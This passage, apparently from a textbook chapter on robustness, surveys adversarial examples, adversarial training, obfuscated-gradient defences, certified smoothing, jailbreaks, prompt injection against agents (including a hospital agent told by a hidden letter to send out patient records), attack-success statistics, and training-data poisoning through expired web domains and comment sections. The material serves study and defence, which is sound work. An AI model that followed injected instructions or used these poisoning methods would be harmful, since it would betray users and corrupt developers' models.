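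Neither version explains why training produces such exposed models. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in the data. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature φ useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the attacker's worst change:

useful: E[y · φ(x)] > 0

robust: E[min y · φ(x + δ) over permitted δ] > 0

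A useful feature can fail the second condition. Suppose a slide yields 1,000 weak measurements, each equal to 0.1 · y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One measurement gives the right label 54% of the time, but the sum of all 1,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.2 toward the wrong label, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the average of each measurement changes from 0.1 · y to −0.1 · y, and the sum has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. Unlike the scanner mark in the earlier shortcut example, the sum predicts the label on all natural slides, so no natural test set would expose this weakness.

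To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabeled it as that class. For example, a photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat" while still looking like a dog. They then trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled ones.

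| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new class for every photograph of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the view that adversarial changes merely exploit quirks of one network. In that training set, everything a person can see points to the wrong label, so a network that learned from visible content would call dogs "cats" in the test. The trained network could reach 43.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, only if the tiny alterations carried real information about cats.

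Models trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features, which may explain why attacks transfer from one model to another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered photographs, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

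Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to patterns that mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful, arguing that a model should be able to learn good representations from truly useful features alone. The linear and feature explanations are compatible, however. The classifier in the example with 1,000 measurements is linear and uses a fragile feature.

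### Adversarial training and what it costs

If ordinary training rewards fragile features, developers can change what training rewards. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

For each batch of training images, Mądry and colleagues run PGD against the current network, so the attacks change as the network does. They then update the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

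The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack and allowed it to make large changes, the networks learned to handle only the narrow range of changes it produced and had no resistance to PGD. The network must also be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task from unaltered images.

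On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, their large network had these accuracies:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs, ordinary training | 95.2% |
| Unaltered photographs, adversarial training | 87.3% |
| One-step attack, adversarial training | 56.1% |
| PGD with 20 steps, adversarial training | 45.8% |

One addition to the slide example shows how adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. Suppose each slide also has one strong measurement, which equals y on 95% of slides and −y on the rest. Changes of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign, so a classifier that uses only this measurement is 95% accurate with or without an attack. A classifier that uses the sum of the faint measurements is 99.9% accurate without an attack and 0.1% accurate with one. Adversarial training favours the strong measurement over the sum, which ordinary training favours, and this lowers accuracy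 on unaltered slides by about five percentage points.

Making a classifier robust to adversarial examples does not inevitably lower its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Ilyas and colleagues describe distributions for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, the trade-off is common. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained networks of two sizes with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, and at both sizes, greater robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

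Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks occur. If the ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets every attacked photograph wrong, adversarial training raises accuracy by 45.8 points on attacked photographs and lowers it by 7.9 points on the others. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if attackers have altered more than about 15% of the inputs. It may still be worthwhile at a much lower share if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary error.

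### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to work because they made the standard attacks fail, but other methods still found adversarial examples easily. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. The developers of all nine claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that were missing, random or unusable, and Athalye and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for each kind.

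| What spoils the gradient | Example | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful slope | Rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels | Run the step as usual, but replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
| Randomness | Resizing each image at random before classifying it | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long calculation | Cleaning the image with repeated passes through another network | Search only among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged |

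Rounding shows why the first method works. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero and PGD does not change the image. But the rounded image is close to the original, so the gradient at the rounded image is accurate enough for PGD to use instead.

Athalye and colleagues kept these attacks within the threat model that each defence was claimed to withstand. The attacks reduced six of the seven defences to accuracies between 0% and 9%, measured without the adversarial training that some of them included. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two remaining defences were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% on CIFAR-10, close to the figure they had reported, and the other kept 15% against changes about half as large.

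Developers should suspect that an attack is too weak if a one-step attack beats an iterated one, if an attacker who sees only outputs beats one who sees the whole model, or if random search finds errors that a gradient attack misses. They should also be suspicious if the success rate doesn't rise with the budget or doesn't reach 100% when there is no limit. Mądry and colleagues applied similar reasoning to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so the reported accuracy only showed that the attack was weak.

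Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence works, because that would require showing that no attack succeeds. Athalye and colleagues said that the signs might not cover every case, but researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports this trend and finds that the list misses some defences based on random noise.

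### A guarantee from random noise

Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input. The base classifier f labels every copy, and the smoothed classifier g gives the most common label as its answer. If f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below

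R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer of g. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and sometimes smaller radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.5 and p_A of at least 0.9, the radius is at least 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof considers the worst possible base classifier, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the input is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.64, from the boundary. If the attacker moves the input by less than that, more than half of the copies stay on the correct side and the majority answer doesn't change. Any other base classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

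Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, because that would mean checking every possible noisy copy, as *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) points out. Developers estimate it from a sample instead. If 920 of 1,000 copies get the same label, p_A is at least about 0.9 with 99% confidence. Even if all 1,000 agreed, the lower limit on p_A would be about 0.995 and the radius about 1.3. Larger radii need more samples or more noise, but more noise makes the images harder to classify.

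A radius of 0.64 is small for an attacker who can change every pixel. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only about 3 of 255 brightness levels within that radius. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of 8 levels, which can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of the method to regions of other shapes. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will not change, so a wrong answer can have a large certified radius.

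### Progress on a common benchmark

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, made empirical defences easier to compare. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its rules exclude defences with zero gradients, random answers or optimisation loops, the features that had made earlier results misleading. By 2024 the leading CIFAR-10 networks were far more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, partly because they were larger and trained on generated images, but they were still much less accurate on attacked photographs than on unaltered ones.

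Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far increases in computing power, data and model size could close that gap. They predicted that accuracy under attack would grow slowly and then plateau below 100%. People also misclassified some of the attacked photographs, because some alterations within the budget made the original object unrecognisable. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the benchmark's assumption that the correct label never changes.

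### Attackers without a perturbation budget

Critics object that small-norm attacks are a poor model of real attackers, who have no reason to limit each pixel's change to 8 brightness levels. Nick Frosst, a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could remove the sign. Researchers at the security company McAfee made a Tesla's driver-assistance system misread a speed limit sign by sticking a plainly visible two-inch strip of black tape on it.

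The small-norm model has practical advantages. Small changes usually leave the correct label unchanged, so researchers can test thousands of inputs without asking people to relabel them. They can also compare different defences by the same standard. A defence's failure under this model is informative because an attacker with more freedom can do at least as much damage, but its success is much weaker evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues note that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited robustness under other measures of distance, and Mądry and colleagues themselves called for broader notions of similarity between images.

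Road signs show what changes when an attack leaves the computer. The attacker cannot set each pixel that the camera records, and a change that works from one distance may fail from another. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed black and white stickers that made classifiers read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They optimised the stickers over many views of the sign, much as an attacker averages over the randomness in a defence:

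maximise E[ℓ(f(t(x + δ)), y)] over δ, for random views t

The stickers covered a small part of the sign and looked like ordinary vandalism, so a driver would still know what the sign meant. The experiments tested sign classifiers rather than complete vehicles, which may also use maps or several frames of video. Chen and Liu list similar attacks that use spectacle frames, T-shirts and make-up.

Adversarial inputs can also be moves in a board game. KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays better than the strongest humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using only legal moves. This adversary usually won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo failed to detect in time. The attack steered the game into positions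 that were rare in KataGo's training. The adversary was not a better player in general, since amateurs could beat it. A human expert also learned to use the same trick against KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-built examples of the ring position, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of it but not to recognise it in general.

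## Adversarial inputs to language models and agents

Someone attacking a language model can write almost any text, whereas the program that beat KataGo could make only legal Go moves. A language model also generates text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. If it works as an agent, it uses software tools to take actions such as sending emails or editing files.

Most research concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input, usually from the user, that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, such as helping with a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, and the user is usually the victim. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort referral letters, and one letter contains hidden text telling the agent to send patient records to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the agent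 follows that text as though a doctor had typed it.

### Attacks without a size limit

An attacker who alters an image looks for the change, no larger than ε, that causes the highest loss. The corresponding problem for a language model is to

find a text a for which h(f(c, a)) = 1

Here a is the text that the attacker controls, c is everything else the model reads, f is the model, and h is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. In a jailbreak, a can be the user's whole side of the conversation, while in the hospital example it is one letter. The attacker can put text only in certain places, but there is no agreed measure of a "small" change to that text.

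Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why nothing has replaced ε for language models. An image attack needs a limit on how much it changes the image, because the correct label depends on the image. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label, so it isn't an attack. But a language model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the user words the request, so every wording is a possible attack.

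Worst-case risk is not very informative unless the attacker's effort is limited. If, for every forbidden task, some text gets the model to comply, the risk is 100%, whether an attacker would find that text in one attempt or a million. Evaluators therefore report how often attacks succeed for a given amount of effort.

The search is also harder than it is for images because text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't take a small step along the gradient as PGD does. Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Newer automated attackers use language models. The one in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) is a group of AI agents that exchange notes while they search. A failed search shows only that a particular attacker found nothing with a particular amount of effort.

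### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

For an image classifier, h only has to compare two labels, but for a jailbreak, evaluators have to decide whether the answer was harmful, and they usually use another language model to do this. Rando and colleagues note that many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can also get a near-perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same cases.

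Small errors by the judge matter a great deal when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If p is the true success rate, then

measured rate = 0.9 · p + 0.02 · (1 − p)

A model with a true rate of 1% would score 2.9%, and a model that is ten times safer would score 2.1%.

With agents, a program can often check whether the harmful action took place. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, did this in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In all but a few scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The remaining scenarios used just one of these checks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but its official success rate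 was 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also passed the concealment check.

A model can have a low attack success rate because it does very little. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) therefore also reports utility under attack, the share of users' tasks that the agent still completes when the material it works with contains an injection.

### Where safety training runs out

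Safety training shows a model examples of harmful requests and hidden instructions, with the right response to each. The examples cover some phrasings, languages, conversation lengths and tools, but not others. A jailbreak therefore resembles covariate shift, because the correct response is still a refusal, but the input is a kind that was rare in training. New groups of users also bring unfamiliar prompts, but an attacker keeps trying prompts until one causes a failure.

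Conversation length is one such gap. The technology company Cisco tested 15 models from five developers with about 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could respond to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
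| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Despite the headline, most of these attacks are jailbreaks in the sense used here. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts but worse in conversations, so a developer who ran only the single-prompt test would have picked the weaker model for a chat service. The conversations averaged about five prompts each, and the attacker's extra chances may explain part of the increase in successful attacks. They don't explain why Nova Micro did better in conversations.

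A model's settings also affect how vulnerable it is to attack. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of variation.

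Prompt injection results also depend on the tools an agent uses. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called tools such as email, 3.1% on agents that operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training. This is only a guess, because the harmful actions also differed between settings and the attackers chose where to spend their time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports similar unevenness in Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, with most of its remaining weakness on a Gray Swan benchmark in operating a screen.

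### How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose two models each fail 1% of attempts in a test with 100 scenarios. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on every attempt in every scenario. Model B always fails in one scenario and never in the other 99. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

After 100 attempts per scenario, an attacker would expect to have broken model A in 63 scenarios but model B in only one.

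Published results fall between these extremes. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The other two come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published alongside the model.

| Model | First attempt | After more attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
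|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The tests differ, so only the last two rows are comparable. In every row the rate rises more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

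The choice of denominator can change a result just as much. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Opus 5, with reasoning on, failed in 0.56% of attempts, but it failed at least once in 13 scenarios, about a third of the total. In the Gray Swan competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the roughly 68,000 that participants submitted for judging after seeing the agent's response.

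The relevant figure depends on the attacker. If the hospital's agent reads a malicious letter only once, the single-attempt rate applies. A persistent attacker could send a new letter every day, though repeated failures would give the hospital more chances to notice.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

The cheapest test replays a stored set of attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares this with an attacker who revises each injection in response to the agent, stopping after a success or 64 attempts. It covers seven agents and 1,024 tasks. Four of the agents had these success rates:

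| Agent's model | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, aimed only at the agent's answer | Adapted, aimed at changing something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

Sonnet 5 appears the least resistant of the four models to the original injections, but it is the most resistant by a wide margin after the attacks are adapted. Some of the increase in attack success may come from having 64 attempts instead of one. For Kimi K2, 64 independent attempts at a 0.59% success rate would have succeeded on about 32% of tasks, so adaptation probably accounts for most of the increase. The same calculation gives 73% for Sonnet 5, which is more than the measured rate, so its result doesn't show how much adaptation and the extra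 attempts each contributed.

Adaptive tests have exposed the same problem in separate defences, as they did earlier for images. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* describes earlier work in which attackers raised their success rate against twelve defences from nearly 0% to over 90% by rewriting their injections.

Adaptive tests are hard to repeat, however. The same paper points out that hardly any adaptive attacker can be rerun on a new model, because most researchers withhold their code or attack models for fear of misuse. Rando and colleagues add that companies update their models without announcing it, so two teams may test different systems under the same name.

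Some tests that developers call adaptive are only partly adaptive. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker had learned from earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. As with images, an attack developed on other models can be much weaker than one made for the target. Opus 5's low rate in coding may therefore be partly due to the attacker's training on other models.

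### Attack rates in 2026

The developers' own figures improved quickly during the year. Anthropic's browser test consisted of 129 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each. With reasoning on, these were the success rates:

| Model | Attempts, no added safeguards | Environments broken, no added safeguards | Environments broken, strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
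| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The strongest safeguards combine a detector that looks for instructions in incoming material with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on the zero in the last column, which is the result for the model with its safeguards. The model alone failed in 11 environments. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of real use, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

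Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. When tested as an agent, though, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models did, so a model that is better at resisting hidden instructions may not also be better at refusing malicious users.

OpenAI's published figures are hard to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card covers only known attacks in one setting and gives a robustness score where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's scores for the later GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, which are hidden in outside material. The agent therefore failed 0.01% of the direct tests and about 2.9% of the indirect ones.

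Independent tests show much wider differences between developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, prompt injections succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose parameters are public. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also measures jailbreaks. The chance that a single attempt would get help with biological weapons was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% and 5.7%, respectively.

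Rando and colleagues warned in 2025 that newer models might be harder to attack on average without being much safer in the worst case. The 2026 results show large gains in robustness against attackers using a fixed amount of effort, at least for some developers. They don't show whether models are much safer in the worst case, because nobody knows how close these attackers came to the strongest possible attack. Rando and colleagues recommend also studying narrower problems with precise definitions, such as the one ε provided for images. They acknowledge the counterargument that researchers dropped limits like ε to study real attackers.

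### Poor generalisation or a missing boundary

Researchers disagree about why prompt injection works. One explanation is that models generalise badly from their safety training, as they do under other kinds of shift. Another is that the design is at fault, because the model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text. SuperAlign attributes this view to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warned that current designs cannot reliably separate instructions from data and that the problem may never be fully solved within the model.

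The correct response to an instruction can depend on who wrote it. In the hospital example, an instruction to send patient records may be right if a doctor types it and wrong if it arrives in a letter. Chat software marks which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to respect those marks, but a model can still give them too little weight. This resembles the employment model that had no information about education, except that here the model has the information it needs and may not use it.

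The large differences between models favour the first explanation. Attacks in the Gray Swan competition succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, although the first two models had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge. All three process instructions and data as one sequence, so the lack of a boundary between the two can't explain these differences. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

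They also found evidence that models share a weakness. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. This could come from a flaw in the models' common design or from gaps that different companies' training has in common.

A model may ignore a hidden instruction because it came from the wrong source or only because it looked dangerous. Testing with harmless instructions could help to distinguish these explanations. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* argues for such tests and finds that leading models still follow harmless injected instructions. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks meant only to alter an agent's answer succeeded more often than attacks meant to change something in an application. Both results suggest that the models rely partly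 on how harmful an instruction seems, though altering an answer may also be an easier task.

If poor generalisation is the cause, developers should train on a wider range of attacks, but a larger set of attacks is not necessarily more varied. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may repeat one attack many times. Like reweighting, repeating familiar examples does not make up for kinds of input missing from the training data.

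If the missing boundary is the cause, the remedy is to change the system around the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two of Microsoft's methods. Spotlighting separates untrusted text from the rest of the input, but it still relies on the model to treat that text differently. FIDES controls where information can flow, using rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from determining their actions.

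These restrictions make an agent less useful when users want it to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a manual. They also do little against jailbreaks, where the harmful instruction comes from the user. The hospital would lose little by using them. An agent that sorts letters doesn't need to send patient records anywhere, so the hospital can withhold that ability, and a hidden instruction to send them will fail even if the model follows it.

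## Poisoned training data without a trigger

An attacker can alter an input only if they have access to it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails, but can send the organisation other messages that may end up in the filter's training data. If the attack works, the trained filter will block the competitor's ordinary emails without further action by the retailer.

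### A two-level problem

The attacker chooses some of the training examples, the developer trains on them along with everything else, and only the trained model shows whether the attack worked. In symbols, the attacker looks for the poison D_p that solves

maximise G(θ*) over permitted D_p, where θ* minimises the average loss on D and D_p together

Here D is the rest of the training data, θ* is the parameters that training produces, and G measures how well the trained model achieves the attacker's goal. G is the average loss on ordinary inputs if the attacker wants the model to fail in general, or the probability that the model gives a particular answer to a particular input if the attacker wants that answer.

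Suppose a tumour classifier uses one measurement per slide and sets its threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. The training set has 100 healthy slides with an average of 2 and 100 tumour slides with an average of 6, so the threshold is 4. An attacker wants the model to miss one patient's tumour, which measures 4.3. The attacker adds ten slides that measure 9 and are labelled "no tumour", which raises the healthy average to 290/110, or 2.64, and the threshold to 4.32. The model now misses the tumour without any change to that patient's slide.

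The attacker could work backwards to the value of 9 because a formula connects the data to the threshold, but deep networks have no such formula. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact two-level problem as intractable for them. It reports that some researchers had concluded from the failure of earlier approximations that neural networks resist poisoning better than other models, but it presents an approximation that works, even against networks trained from scratch.

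### Goals and labels

The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) classifies poisoning attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goal and whether the poisoned examples have correct labels. Four attacks on the tissue-slide classifier show how these two criteria combine.

| | Wrong labels | Correct labels (clean-label) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower performance overall | Relabel many slides of both classes. | Alter many slides so that the model learns features that are useless on ordinary slides. |
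| Change chosen answers | Relabel slides that resemble one patient's. | Alter a few healthy slides so that the model confuses one patient's tumour with them. |

Attacks on overall performance can do a lot of damage with little poisoned data. Shafahi and colleagues cite an earlier result in which changing 3% of the training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even with strong defences. A developer with a clean test set would notice a drop of that size, but an attack on one chosen input may add no errors to the test set. For this reason, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) calls such attacks undetectable from overall performance.

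Poisoning with wrong labels is easier for an attacker than clean-label poisoning, but it is easier to catch. A pathologist who reviewed the ten added slides would see that they show tumours and that their labels are wrong. Clean-label poisoning passes such a review because the reviewer agrees with every label.

### How a correctly labelled example can do harm

A network that classifies photographs first turns each one into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer then draws a boundary between the classes in the space of those features. Shafahi and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a dog so that its features were close to those of one particular photograph of a fish, the target. The altered photograph still looked like the same dog, so anyone labelling it would correctly call it a dog. To fit that label during training, the last layer has to move its boundary so that the altered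 photograph falls on the dog side. Because the target's features are so close, it usually ends up on the dog side too.

They tried this 1,099 times on a pretrained network, each time with a different target and a single altered photograph among 1,801 training images. They retrained only the last layer. Every attack succeeded, and the network was typically more than 99% confident in its wrong answer. Test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The set-up partly explains the perfect success rate, since the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images and could fit every image exactly.

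The attack is harder when developers retrain the whole network, because the network can then change its features as well as the boundary. In a test on CIFAR-10, an attack with a single altered image failed because retraining separated the image from its target. With 50 altered images made from different originals, attempts to make the network classify a bird as a dog succeeded about 60% of the time. Unusual targets were easier to attack. The success rate was 70% for the aeroplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence and 53% for aeroplanes chosen at random.

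Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network's parameters but not its training data. This assumption is realistic when a developer starts from a public pretrained network. Zhu and colleagues made poisoned images that also worked on networks the attacker had not seen.

### Getting poison into web data

Most poisoning research assumes the attacker can add examples to the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested that assumption for data from the web. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each developer has to download the images again. An address can change owners, and the new owner can serve a different image from the one the dataset's compilers saw. Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets,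 each with hundreds of millions of images, for $60. Text collections have a related weakness. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then will preserve it.

To test whether so little data could matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of one dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of trials. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none.

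Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where anyone can add text to a page that belongs to someone else. They also followed the planted text through the processing that turns web pages into training data, which Carlini and colleagues had not done. The probability that a comment ends up in the training set is

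P(include) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They estimated each factor on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many training sets. They took the filters from Dolma 3, an openly documented dataset. The estimates below start from 100,000 pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
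| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

That is about 0.13% of pages. Most of the loss occurs because few pages have comment sections and because the filters judge the whole page, so the filters remove few comments for being malicious. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters only slightly more often than pages with malicious comments, at 7.2% against 5.5%. An attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in an experiment on backdoors, would have to attempt about 190,000 randomly chosen pages.

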